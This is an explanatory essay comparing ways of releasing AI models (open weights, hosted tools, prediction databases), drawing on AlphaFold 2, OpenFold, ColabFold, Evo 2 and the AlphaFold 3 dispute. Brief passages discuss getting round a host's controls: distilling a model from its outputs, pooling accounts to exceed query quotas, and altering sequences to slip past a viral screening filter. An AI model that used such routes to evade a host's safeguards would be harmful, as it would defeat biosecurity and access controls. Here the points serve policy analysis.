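# Staged release of powerful AI systems: open code, hosted tools and public databases compared

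## What can be released, and what "in stages" means

Staged release means making an artificial intelligence (AI) system available in steps, where each step reaches more people, offers a stronger version or allows fuller use than the last. OpenAI used the term in 2019 for the release of its language model GPT-2, and developers of general-purpose and scientific models have since staged their releases in quite different ways. The argument for releasing in stages is that nobody can predict well what people will do with a new system, and some ways of sharing it cannot be undone.

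In *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) sort the parts of a model that a developer can share into datasets, code and weights. The training data are the examples the model learned from, and the weights are the numbers it learned, often billions of them. The code includes the program that trains the model and the program that runs it. People often call a model "open source" when they can download its weights. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that "open-weight" is the accurate term, because most such releases leave out the training data and training process. "Open code" means published source code, with or without the weights.

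Most users never handle these parts. They reach a model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another.

### The model as a function

A trained model can be treated as a mathematical function f that takes an input x, such as a question or a photograph, and returns an output f(x). The code sets the general form of the function, and the weights, written θ, determine the specific function of that form.

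A developer who publishes the weights, along with code to run them, releases f itself. Anyone who downloads them can compute f(x) for any x their hardware can handle. They can also fine-tune the model by training it further on their own data, which changes θ into a nearby θ′. Publishing only the code releases much less, because the recipient must train the model from scratch to find θ.

With a hosted tool, the developer keeps f on machines it controls. A user u sends an input x and gets f(x) back if the developer's rules allow it. We can write these rules as a function r(u, x) that equals 1 if the request is allowed and 0 if it is refused, and the developer can change r at any time.

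For a prediction database, the developer picks a set of inputs S, computes f(x) for each x in S and publishes the results. Users cannot look up a prediction for an input outside S, even if the database has an API. For example, the API of the AlphaFold Protein Structure Database, a public store of predicted protein shapes, does not run a model. A program sends it a protein's catalogue number and receives links to files that already exist (Varadi, Anyango and colleagues, 2021, *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*).

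Five practical differences follow. Coverage comes straight from the definitions: every x, every x that r lets through, or only S.

Only people who hold the weights, θ, can freely modify the model, including by removing the developer's safety training. Tse and colleagues add that one person who does this can pass the altered copy to everyone else. Someone without θ can partly get around the restriction by collecting enough pairs of x and f(x) to train a new model to imitate f, which researchers call distillation. Shevlane (2022) suggests in *Structured access* that hosts limit distillation with quotas on queries. A downloadable database has no quota because its purpose is to give away pairs, but pairs from a narrow S may not be enough to copy f well.

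The three forms of release also differ sharply in how much the developer can see of what people do with the model. The host of a tool can see every query, because each one passes through its machines. A developer who publishes weights gets no data back about their use. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a 2026 paper on tiered access, notes that safety tests on the original model do not carry over to the modified versions that others make from it. The host of a database can count visits and downloads, but doesn't learn what happens to a file afterwards.

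Tse and colleagues note that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Publishing weights is therefore irreversible, and so is publishing a database that people can download whole. The AlphaFold database offers bulk downloads of up to 23 terabytes, according to the review *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* (2024). Downloaded copies would remain even if its hosts shut down the website.

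Using a released model still takes skill and hardware. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish making a model available from making it usable. By their figures, running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight language model from Meta, required at least eight NVIDIA H100 chips, or about $200,000 of hardware before servers. Most people in early 2025 could therefore get the weights for free but could not afford to run them. Through an API, the same model cost $5 per million tokens (word fragments) of input.

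| | Open weights | Hosted tool | Prediction database |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which inputs does it cover? | Any the user's hardware can handle | Any the developer's rules allow | Only those the developer chose |
| Can users modify the model? | Yes | Only if the host offers it, on the host's terms | No, users never have the model |
| Does the developer see the use? | No | Yes, query by query | Visits and downloads only |
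| Can the developer withdraw access? | No | Yes, though users keep past outputs | Can close the site, but not recall copies |
| What does the user need? | Technical skill, and for large models very costly hardware | A browser, or a short program | A browser, or storage for bulk copies |

A public database restricts inputs and modification the most of the three. But it is as permanent as a release of open weights and requires the least of its users, so it is not a midpoint between open and closed.

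### Levels of release, and ways of staging them

The best-known scale of openness, from *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), has six levels, from most closed to most open. Nobody outside the developer can use a fully closed system. The second level is gradual or staged release. At the third, hosted access, people can enter inputs and read outputs through an interface, as with the image generator Midjourney. API access also allows more research and sometimes fine-tuning. A downloadable system comes with its weights, and a fully open one comes with everything, including the training data, as with the language model BLOOM.

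Solaiman's levels do not include one for a database of outputs. If a developer published 200 million predictions and nothing else, the model would count as fully closed, which badly misdescribes what the public had received. The omission makes sense for the systems Solaiman had in mind, because nobody can list in advance the prompts that people will want to give a chatbot. But biology has catalogues of proteins and genes, so a developer can choose an S that covers much of what researchers will ask.

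The staged level also differs from the other levels in describing a process over time rather than a state. Solaiman acknowledges that GPT-2 would count as downloadable today. A release can be staged in at least three ways.

A developer can release a weaker version first. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, publishing smaller models before the largest. In the notation above, the developer releases a weaker function g, watches what people do with it, and releases f later.

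A developer can instead give access to a short list of people first and then lengthen the list. This works much better for hosted tools than for downloads. Solaiman calls gating unreliable for downloadable systems, because an approved user can send the files to others.

A developer can also release a system in stages by giving less complete access first, such as queries before fine-tuning or a hosted tool before the weights. Enlarging a database over time is another example. In 2022, Stability AI hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion before publishing the weights. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release began, so the company lost control of the timetable.

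Developers often combine these. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists phased access among the safety measures that developers must consider. In the firm's description, access begins with an API for registered users and widens once monitoring has gone well. This stages both who has access and how complete that access is.

Because the lines are separate, a company that promises only "staged release" commits to little. The LessWrong post *staged release* argues that the term has no precise definition for models available only through an API. It also questions whether staging achieves much when a model is barely stronger than those already available. One commenter replied that the term does rule out publishing the weights straight away. That seems right for staging by users or by completeness of access, since publishing the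 weights ends both at once. It does not fit GPT-2, where OpenAI published weights at every stage and held back only the larger models.

### Structured access

Shevlane uses the term "structured access" for the alternative to handing over the model file. The developer controls how users interact with the AI system, in order to prevent harmful use and to stop users from getting round the restrictions by altering or rebuilding the system. The idea rests on a distinction between a model as information, which can be copied and inspected, and a model as a tool, which can be applied to a task. Shevlane compares access to the tool with a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

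Two sets of controls make this work. Use controls govern who may do what. Some are built into the software, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, and others are procedural, such as vetting users or capping their queries. Modification and reproduction controls protect the use controls, mainly by keeping the model's parameters, θ, private. For biology, the procedural controls matter most. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that biological models cannot detect a user's intent or refuse a request, so the safeguards have to be outside the model.

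Shevlane mainly argues against the compromise of publishing some of the information and withholding the rest, because no amount of know-how enables only the good uses. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose outputs were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either couldn't generate text or found substitute code online and had a complete working system. Shevlane puts GPT-2's staged release in the same category and does not count it as structured access, since model size is a crude control and anyone could modify what OpenAI had published.

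The standard objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the developer. Shevlane replies that open release leaves each user free to use the technology but gives them no say over how anyone else uses it, and that governments or independent bodies could set the access rules instead of companies. Structured access therefore need not leave companies in charge, though this reply is less reassuring where no outside body sets the rules.

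Published predictions are also hard to classify. Shevlane groups DeepMind's early release of AlphaFold predictions for COVID-19 proteins with cloud-based deployment because the model never left the developer's hardware. That is true of the model, but its predictions are information, and Shevlane also warns that whoever shares information cannot take it back and that recipients can pass it on.

### What DeepMind released for AlphaFold 2

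A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. The order of the amino acids is now easy to read, but working out the shape by experiment can take months or years. By 2021 scientists had done it for around 100,000 of the billions of proteins with known sequences. AlphaFold 2, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, predicts the shape. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. The input x is the amino-acid sequence, together with related sequences from other organisms and, where they exist, known structures of similar proteins. The output f(x) gives the coordinates of every atom in the protein except the hydrogens, with a confidence score for each position in the chain. In a blind test in 2020, its median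 error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee, which includes machine-learning researchers, ethicists, security experts and policy staff, meets every two weeks to vet the company's projects. According to *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022), DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts about AlphaFold, who on the whole saw little added risk. The committee then endorsed several releases to meet several needs.

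Peer-reviewed papers with open code were for researchers who wanted to implement the method and improve on it. According to DeepMind's installation notes, these researchers needed a Linux machine, a modern NVIDIA graphics chip and up to 3 terabytes of disk space.

DeepMind built the database for everyone else. It worked with EMBL-EBI, a public European institute that already ran the field's main data services, so that anyone could look up a protein about as easily as they search the web. The database also saved a great deal of computing. Jumper and colleagues timed one prediction for a mid-sized protein at 1.1 minutes on a single chip. At that rate, predicting the more than 200 million structures in the database by 2022 would take one chip about 400 years. DeepMind had considered leaving out the predictions in which the model had low confidence, but the outside experts persuaded it to include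 them, and the database shows them with prominent labels.

Within a week of publishing the code, DeepMind also added a notebook on Google Colab, a service that runs code on Google's computers from a browser. People whose protein was not in the database could paste in its sequence and get a predicted structure from a slightly simplified version of AlphaFold, without installing anything.

The main paper and the code came out on 15 July 2021, and the database opened a week later, on 22 July. That day's launch post, *Putting the power of AlphaFold into the world's hands* (Hassabis, 2021), already linked to the notebook. This order is the reverse of a cautious staged release, since the fullest form of access came first and the easiest forms followed. It also meant that the notebook gave DeepMind none of the control that hosting can bring, because anyone DeepMind turned away could download the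 model instead. When a developer offers several forms of access at once, it can restrict use only as much as the least restricted form does, and users need only as much effort as the easiest form takes.

The committee also endorsed hands-on partnerships, a kind of access not shown in the table. DeepMind offered them because advisers had warned that a free tool might widen the gap between well-funded and poorly funded fields. One was with the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, on Chagas disease and leishmaniasis.

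## Open code and model weights

Outsiders have used AlphaFold 2's published code and weights to run large batches of predictions, study how the model behaves and build it into their own software, all without asking DeepMind. DeepMind left some parts out of the release, and the work of replacing them gives a fair idea of how valuable each part is.

### What AlphaFold 2's repository contained

The repository contains the inference pipeline, the code that uses existing weights to predict a protein's structure from its sequence, but not the code that trained the model. DeepMind's installation script downloads the weights separately. They are small, at 5.3 gigabytes for fifteen versions of the model. DeepMind used five of these versions in the 2020 blind test. Another five also estimate how well the model has placed the parts of a protein relative to each other. The last five, called AlphaFold-Multimer,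 came later and predict how several proteins fit together in a complex.

Public databases of known proteins take up nearly all of the disk space, filling 2.62 terabytes once unpacked. AlphaFold searches them for sequences related to the protein it is modeling and lines these up in an alignment. The pattern of differences among the sequences holds clues to the protein's shape.

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code and weights under different licences. The code carries the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. DeepMind (2024) uses the same licence for the source code of AlphaFold 3, the successor model. The AlphaFold 2 weights first came out under a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-NC 4.0, which allows sharing and adaptation but not commercial use. In January 2022, according to the documentation of OpenFold, an outside project to rebuild AlphaFold 2, DeepMind replaced this with CC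 BY 4.0, which allows commercial use and mainly requires credit. Google DeepMind's *Releases*, the repository's change log, lists the switch under version 2.1.2, with the weights themselves unchanged. For about six months, then, a drug company could build on the code but could not use the weights commercially.

DeepMind published improved Multimer weights twice more in 2022. Its notes include instructions for downloading the older sets, so a laboratory can finish a project with the version it started with.

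Users can run the model in bulk with no quota, limited only by their hardware and time. DeepMind supplied no script for this but expected that users could easily write one. On a single A100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip, a protein of 100 amino acids takes about 5 seconds, one of 1,000 takes 96 seconds and one of 5,000 takes more than five hours, not counting the search for related sequences.

Having the model also lets people find uses that its developer did not plan. The first release of AlphaFold 2 was for single proteins and had no official way to predict complexes, but outsiders soon found two. Yoshitaka Moriwaki, a biotechnologist at the University of Tokyo, joined two sequences with a flexible linker and gave them to the model as if they were one protein, which often worked. The other method changes how the amino acids are numbered. AlphaFold 2 uses the difference between two amino acids'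 positions in the chain, but it treats all differences of 32 or more as the same. Adding a large enough number to every position in the second protein therefore makes the model handle the two proteins as separate chains. Neither method required retraining, but the second required control over an internal input, which a web form that accepts only a sequence would not have offered.

### The cost of rebuilding what is missing

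Some developers publish the code but withhold the weights, as DeepMind did in 2023 with AlphaMissense, its model for rating mutations. With AlphaFold 2, it published the weights but not the training code or training data. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the missing parts in *OpenFold* and retrained the model from scratch. The resources they used are a good guide to what someone with only the code would need.

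The team started with the data. The raw sequences and structures were public, but the millions of alignments DeepMind had computed from them were not. *OpenProteinSet* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2023) describes the team's replacement set, which contains more than 16 million alignments and took over four million hours of computation.

AlphaFold 2 had also learned partly from predicted structures, a technique called self-distillation, because experiments had supplied only about 132,000 distinct structures. The OpenFold team needed around 270,000 predictions to use the same technique. Training a first model to produce them would have cost too much, so the team used DeepMind's published weights. Even this retraining "from scratch" therefore depended on the release of the weights.

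The OpenFold training run took about 50,000 GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics chip) on 44 A100s, or roughly 47 days of continuous use. OpenFold matched AlphaFold 2 on 90 protein domains from the 2022 blind test, averaging 73.8 out of 100 compared with 74.6, a difference well inside the margin of error.

Anyone who can download the weights, a 5.3-gigabyte file, can use the model without training it. A small laboratory that has only the code knows precisely how the model is built but cannot afford to train it.

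But the only barrier is cost, which is lower for people who will accept a slightly worse model. OpenFold reached about 90% of its final accuracy after 1,500 GPU hours, 3% of the total. A version trained on just 1,000 protein chains scored 0.64 on a common accuracy scale from 0 to 1. The first AlphaFold had a median score of 0.62 in the 2018 blind test, where it was the best system, though on different proteins. Withholding weights probably stops most individuals and small groups, but it only delays a well-funded laboratory. The OpenFold team released its first version of the training data in June 2022, less than a year after DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code.

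Until OpenFold supplied the missing parts, only DeepMind could retrain the AlphaFold 2 design for new tasks, as it had done to make Multimer. Other groups then built on OpenFold's code for projects such as ESMFold, which predicts structures without alignments. Because OpenFold uses the same design as AlphaFold 2, its users can load either DeepMind's weights or OpenFold's own.

### How outsiders built ColabFold

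Publishing weights also lets other people host the model. The best-known example for AlphaFold 2 is ColabFold, a free tool from academic researchers in Germany, South Korea, Japan and the United States. Mirdita, Schütze and colleagues (2022) built it to help researchers who lacked the disk space and graphics chip that AlphaFold needs.

For a typical protein, most of the wait is the search for related sequences, which can take hours. ColabFold moves this search to a shared server and uses MMseqs2, a program 40 to 60 times faster than those in DeepMind's version. Much of the gain comes from comparing the user's protein with 29.3 million representative sequences, one for each cluster of similar sequences, instead of all 277.5 million sequences in one of the main databases. The server then looks at the other members of only the clusters that match. The team also merged two other large databases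 and kept just the ten most diverse sequences in each cluster. This cut the memory needed for the merged database from about 517 gigabytes to 84, so the server can keep it in memory and avoid slow reads from disk.

ColabFold also saves time on the prediction. For each protein, AlphaFold normally spends several minutes compiling, or preparing its program for a protein of that size. ColabFold pads proteins of similar length to a common size and reuses the compiled program. AlphaFold also runs five models on each protein and feeds each prediction back through the model three times to refine it. ColabFold users can set it to stop as soon as the confidence score is high enough.

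With all of these changes, large batches run about 90 times faster, and single predictions about five times faster on average. Mirdita and colleagues predicted the structures of 1,762 proteins, nearly all those of the microbe *Methanocaldococcus jannaschii*, in 48 hours on one desktop graphics card.

ColabFold's speed came with almost no loss of accuracy. Across the targets of the 2020 blind test, ColabFold scored 0.887 and AlphaFold 2 scored 0.888 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. On the hardest targets, ColabFold scored 0.826 and DeepMind's notebook, which searches a smaller set of databases, scored 0.744. The team had tuned ColabFold's search settings on those hard targets, so this comparison probably overstates its advantage somewhat.

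In the browser version, the team's server does the search and Google provides the graphics chip for free, so the user needs only a Google account and an ordinary computer. *Cracking AlphaFold2*, a guide to teaching with the model, recommends ColabFold to instructors whose campus has no computing cluster. The guide's test predictions usually took 30 minutes to an hour, and it warns that large proteins can exhaust the memory. *Foldy*, which presents another web tool for AlphaFold, lists session timeouts, limited chips and poor support for batches among the weaknesses of browser notebooks like ColabFold's. People with bigger jobs can install ColabFold on their own machines. Marine biologists used it to predict the structures of proteins from reef-building corals. Their paper, *Utilizing an artificial intelligence system to build the digital structural proteome*, calls ColabFold's promise to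 make protein folding accessible to all "seemingly not an exaggeration".

In the earlier notation, each new host sets its own rule r(u, x) for who may ask what. DeepMind's notebook was one of several hosts and was not the most accurate on these tests. Someone whom DeepMind refused could have used another website that ran the model, without needing the skill to install it. Sequences that people submit to ColabFold also go to the ColabFold team's server, not to DeepMind.

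### Why a developer cannot take weights back

If DeepMind deleted the AlphaFold 2 weights, it would only stop new downloads from its own address, because the licence lets anyone who has the file share it. DeepMind loosened the terms in January 2022, but it cannot now tighten them for copies already in circulation, because Creative Commons licences are irrevocable for people who keep to their terms. OpenFold's independently trained weights, which are about as accurate, would also still be available under a permissive licence.

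DeepMind cannot monitor how people use the weights, but it asks researchers to cite its paper when they publish results, so it can follow academic use through citations. A company that screens proteins privately may leave no trace. Solaiman and colleagues list this privacy as both a benefit and a risk of running a model locally, because it lets users keep sensitive data to themselves but also protects malicious users.

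A licence does not change this, because it gives legal permission and has no technical effect. During the non-commercial period, the weights ran just as well on a company's computers as on a university's. DeepMind could have enforced the restriction only by discovering a violation and taking legal action. That threat is a reasonable deterrent for a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it does very little to stop someone who plans to cause serious harm and expects to break far more important laws. Licence terms can therefore shape a market, but developers should not rely on them to prevent deliberate misuse.

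### Leaving hazardous data out of training

A safeguard for open weights has to be in the weights. Biological models cannot refuse requests as chatbots do, but their developers can leave hazardous material out of training so that the models learn less about it, a method called data exclusion.

The main example is Evo 2, a model that reads and generates DNA. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* describes its training on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, from more than 128,000 whole genomes and other sequence data. The research institute and its partners left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data. They then published nearly everything, including the weights, training code, inference code and dataset listed in *Genome modelling and design across all domains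 of life with Evo 2*, the scientific paper on the model.

The developers also tested whether the exclusion had worked. ScienceBlog reported that Evo 2 did no better than chance on certain tasks involving the excluded viruses. Testers tried to make it produce proteins from disease-causing viruses, and the developers described the results as "effectively random".

Data exclusion is a safeguard that changes θ, so every copy of Evo 2 starts with the same gap in what it learned, whoever runs it. A filter on a hosted tool is part of the rule r, so it has no effect on anyone who downloads the model. Arc published the dataset, so outsiders can also check what is missing from it. That is harder with a model like AlphaFold 2, whose developer kept the prepared training data private.

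The gap is not permanent, because further training can weaken the safeguard. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a 2026 commentary, argues that evaluators should account for this when they judge a model's risks.

Excluding viruses from the training data also hinders legitimate users, because it makes the model less useful to vaccine researchers as well as to attackers. According to the same commentary, the exclusion made Evo 2 worse at predictions about human viruses. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, which introduces a model built for virology, mentions biosafety as one reason general biological models have been of limited use in that field.

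Developers disagree about how much data to exclude. *Protein Set Transformer*, which describes another model trained on viruses, keeps viral data in and judges the risk to be low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in the training set infect humans. It notes that the developers of ESM3-open, a protein model with public weights, filtered viral sequences out. Such filtering limits only the model it is applied to, since other developers can still train on viral data. It seems worthwhile for a model whose weights will be public, because few other safeguards still work once the weights are downloaded, but it does not guarantee safety.

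### The case for openness

Basdevant and colleagues list more than a dozen reasons to open AI systems, from education to cheaper public procurement. For scientific models, most of the argument rests on four premises: openness lets others scrutinize a model, reproduce results, improve the model, and use it without depending on the developer.

Outside researchers have found weaknesses in AlphaFold 2. Some proteins switch between two very different shapes, and researchers wanted to know whether AlphaFold 2 could work out the second shape or had memorised it. To find out, they needed to know what the model had been trained on, which DeepMind had not released. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* used OpenFold's training list as a substitute, which contained all of the paper's test structures. Bryant and Noé retrained the AlphaFold 2 design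 with the alternative shapes removed. According to the review *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, their version predicted 57% of alternative shapes correctly but did consistently poorly on large changes, and it failed on fold-switching proteins it had not seen in training.

Scrutiny may not require publication. A developer could let selected researchers examine the model on its own machines, as Shevlane's structured access allows, without releasing the weights. Publication does stop the developer from choosing its own critics. But the AlphaFold 2 cases support open weights less strongly than they might seem to, because the researchers mostly needed the training data and a way to retrain the model, and DeepMind's weights supplied neither. Scrutiny is therefore a better argument for publishing data and training code than for publishing weights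 alone.

The premise about reproduction is that others should be able to repeat a scientific result. With fixed weights, a reader can rerun a published prediction years later, whereas the host of a tool may have replaced the model by then. DeepMind warns that even with fixed weights, the output for a few proteins varies between runs or shifts as the sequence databases grow. The prediction for one target from the 2020 test changed because scientists had since deposited so many sequences related to the COVID-19 virus.

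Rerunning a model from its released weights is a weak form of reproduction. It can confirm the outputs the developer reported, but it doesn't test whether the published method produces that model. Only retraining does, and for AlphaFold 2 that took the OpenFold project months of computing. Evo 2's release makes retraining possible in principle because it includes the data and training code, though few groups could afford a training run of that size.

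AlphaFold 2 best supports the premise that outsiders improve open systems. They made it faster, extended it to complexes and made it available to people without the necessary hardware, and DeepMind did not have to foresee or approve any of this. DeepMind still contributed a good deal, since ColabFold's predictions of complexes were most accurate overall with the Multimer weights, although the renumbering method did better on some targets. A hosted tool with a fixed menu of options would not have allowed the same range of work.

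An "improvement" is whatever change the person modifying the model wants, so the freedom that produced ColabFold also allows harmful changes. ColabFold spares students 2 terabytes of databases, but it does the same for everyone else. How much this matters depends on the model. The experts whom DeepMind consulted saw little added risk in AlphaFold 2, so the objection is weak there. Evo 2's developers took a similar worry seriously enough to give up some of the model's usefulness in virology. A developer who cites ColabFold as a reason to publish a quite different model still has to show that its risks are as low as AlphaFold's were.

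Independence from the developer matters because a host can raise prices, retire a version or shut down. Solaiman and colleagues note that people who run a model themselves keep stable access to the same version and can fine-tune it without restriction. However, an available model is not always usable. In *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University report, the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, notes that the necessary data, computing power and expertise can be concentrated far from the people who most need an openly licensed system. A standard exists for certifying "digital public goods", such as open software and data that serve development goals, but no AI system had been formally recognised under it at the time of the report.

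ColabFold partly supports this objection. Most of the people it helps still depend on hosts, since they use Google's free chips and a server that academics maintain. But the ColabFold team published its databases and search program, and anyone can download DeepMind's weights, so if the server closed, another group with a large enough machine could replace it.

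## Hosted tools and the dispute over AlphaFold 3

DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3 on 8 May 2024 but did not release the code or the weights. Outsiders could use the model only through a free website, AlphaFold Server. DeepMind had built the model with Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that works on drug discovery. Unlike AlphaFold 2, AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, metal ions and ligands, which are small molecules, including many drugs, that bind to proteins.

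Google (2024) said that a database covering everything AlphaFold 3 can predict would have been impossible. The 200 million proteins in the AlphaFold database already form about 20 quadrillion different pairs, before anyone adds a third molecule. That is a good reason to offer a tool instead of a database, but it doesn't explain why DeepMind withheld the code, which it had published for AlphaFold 2 alongside the easier forms of access.

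### One request, step by step

AlphaFold Server users register with a Google account, so DeepMind can count each account's jobs and block someone who breaks the rules. But a Google account is weak evidence of identity, because anyone can open one in minutes. *Know Your Scientist* (2026), a proposal for biological AI tools that borrows from banks' checks against money laundering, would have research institutions vouch for their own scientists and take responsibility for vetting them. That would give the host a real name and an accountable employer, but it would also make access harder for people without a recognised institution.

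The terms of use allow only individuals and non-commercial organisations to use the server, and only for non-commercial work, according to *AlphaFold Server*, part of EMBL-EBI's online course on the models. Users may publish and adapt the predictions if they attach a notice of the terms, but they may not train a similar model on them or put them into docking software, which calculates how candidate drugs fit into a protein. A host can enforce such terms a little better than a developer who has published weights, since it can close an account without going to court. The terms keep drug companies out, but they also stop university groups from using the predictions for docking, which is often the next step in looking for a drug.

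The user then pastes in the sequences of any proteins, DNA or RNA, and chooses ligands and ions from a list of common biological ones, such as chlorophyll. They cannot add ligands or ions that are not on the list, so a chemist with a new drug candidate cannot use the server to see how it might bind. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes the model itself as accepting any ligand written in SMILES, a standard way of writing a molecule as text. In the earlier notation, the list is part of the rule r, not the function f.

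Before returning a prediction, the server compares the sequence with a restricted list of viral sequences. If the sequence passes, Google's machines do the computing, which is the main attraction of a hosted tool for people without a graphics chip. EMBL-EBI's *A step-by-step guide to generating predictions with AlphaFold Server* gives typical times of 3 to 6 minutes for a structure of 1,000 tokens and 6 to 8 minutes for one of 3,600. A token is one amino acid, one nucleotide or one atom of a ligand. A job can have at most 5,000 tokens, a limit that mostly affects people who study very large complexes.

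Each user also has a daily quota. The biotechnology magazine GEN reported that DeepMind set it at 10 jobs at launch and soon raised it to 20. By June 2026 it was 30. A quota shares out expensive computing and also hinders distillation. At 30 jobs a day, one account would need about 25 years to collect as many predictions as the OpenFold team used in its retraining. However, people can pool accounts. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) pointed out that a dozen students could together run 7,000 structures a month under the 20-job quota. The reader was defending the server as generous, but the example also shows that a per-account limit does little to stop an organised group.

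The quota affects some honest users much more than others. Roland Dunbrack, a structural biologist at Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia, told GEN that the server would suit a cell biologist interested in one particular interaction. The server was close to useless for people who develop new methods, because they need to run thousands of predictions.

When the job finishes, the user downloads a file with the coordinates of the atoms and the model's confidence scores, but receives no information about how the model produced them. The tool also saves the job to a history, where the user can search for past jobs, rerun them or delete them.

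A host can find patterns in its logs that no single request would show. In the last tier of the scheme in *Know Your Scientist*, the host uses such patterns to look for behaviour that doesn't fit a user's declared research. This reduces confidentiality, since scientists must hand over sequences they may not have published. Hosts handle this differently. GWDG, a German academic computing centre that runs its own protein-prediction service, promises in its *Protein-AI FAQ* to delete sequences and structures after 30 days and not to look at them without the user's permission. It records usernames and timestamps. This policy protects privacy but makes misuse harder to detect, because after 30 days an investigator can find out who used the tool and when, but not what they submitted.

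### The trial of screening

DeepMind presented the restricted list as an experiment. Griffin, Howard and colleagues, in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, wrote that the company would start by blocking "a small number of viral protein sequences" and try to keep false alarms low. They had concluded that AlphaFold 3 added no material risk beyond other available tools, so they did not think it needed the filter, but they wanted to learn how screening might work for future models that did.

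Companies that make DNA to order already screen their customers' sequences, but screening requests to an AI model is a different problem. A DNA order ends in a physical product, whereas most people who ask for a protein's structure only want to understand it. Griffin and colleagues described how best to screen such requests as an open research problem.

The trial seems to have caused users very little trouble. A job fails if its sequence is highly similar to one on the list, but EMBL-EBI says that fewer than 0.1% of jobs fail for any reason, including this one. The blocked jobs will mostly belong to virologists, including people who work on vaccines.

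The server's block on some viral proteins probably prevented very little too. AlphaFold 2's published weights have no filter. DeepMind also helped to publish the public AlphaFold database, which Varadi and colleagues introduced in 2021. In September 2026 the database had a collection of predicted structures for many proteins from human and animal viruses with pandemic potential, to help researchers develop vaccines and antiviral drugs. The server's list may cover different viruses, though, and the server can model combinations of molecules that a researcher would not find ready-made.

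The trial's value therefore depends on what DeepMind learned about how often users triggered the filter, how many of them had legitimate reasons, and whether small changes to a sequence got it past the filter. Griffin and colleagues hoped to share lessons with others working on the problem, but more than two years later, DeepMind does not appear to have published any results.

### A paper without code

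AlphaFold 3 appeared in *Nature* on the day of the announcement. NIH's *alphafold2 on Biowulf*, a help page for users of the US National Institutes of Health's computing cluster, quotes the paper's original statement: "Code is not provided." The paper instead provided pseudocode, a step-by-step description of the algorithms that a programmer would still have to turn into working software.

Dunbrack had reviewed the paper for *Nature*. He asked for the code repeatedly, never got it, and told the editors that publishing without it would be a mistake. His review pointed to the tools and methods that other scientists had built from AlphaFold 2's open code. According to GEN, the journal then published the revised version without showing it to him, although he tried several times to reach the editors.

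Within an hour of publication, Stephanie Wankowicz, a computational biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, was exchanging emails with colleagues who wanted to know how anyone could test the paper's claims. Ten scientists, Dunbrack among them, then wrote to *Nature*. In their letter, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, in *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, made several complaints:

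- *Nature* had asked a reviewer to judge software that he could not run.
- Ten predictions a day were too few to check the paper's broad claims or to apply the model on a large scale.
- The server could not handle new drug-like molecules, so nobody could test one of the paper's central claims.
- Turning the pseudocode into a program that came close to the original would take months, and even then it would be hard to validate against a model that nobody else could freely run.

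By the end of May, more than 1,000 people had signed the letter. They accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but objected to giving the standing of a peer-reviewed article to what they considered an announcement fit for a company website.

*Nature* gave two defences. Its editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch that the journal sometimes accepts papers without open code after weighing factors including "the potential implications for biosecurity", and that it then looks for substitutes such as pseudocode. In an editorial on 22 May, the editors wrote that most of the world's research is privately funded and never reaches a peer-reviewed journal, so journals should work with companies that are willing to submit theirs.

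The biosecurity defence doesn't fit what DeepMind said. John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2 and was a senior author of the AlphaFold 3 paper, told reporters that the company had consulted more than 50 experts and found that the benefits far outweighed the added risk. Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's vice president of research, gave a commercial reason, telling *Nature*'s news team that the company wanted scientists to have access while "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source* (Johnson, 2024) noted that DeepMind had never given biosecurity as its reason for limiting access.

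The server's design also suggests a commercial motive. It excluded companies, drug-like molecules and docking, limits that make more sense as protection for a drug-discovery business than as a defence against bioweapons. Only the limit on a short list of viral sequences was specifically about biosecurity. A commercial motive can be legitimate, but AlphaFold 3 is poor evidence for or against hosting as a safety measure, because DeepMind did not choose hosting for safety.

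### Code for everyone, weights on request

DeepMind quickly conceded. In May, Kohli and Max Jaderberg, the chief AI officer of Isomorphic Labs, said they were working to release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. Johnson objected that a social media post was not binding and that the deadline was a long way off. DeepMind roughly met the deadline. On 11 November, Goddard (2024) told users of a molecular-graphics program about the release in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*. *Nature* published a short notice of the release, *Addendum* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024), on 27 November.

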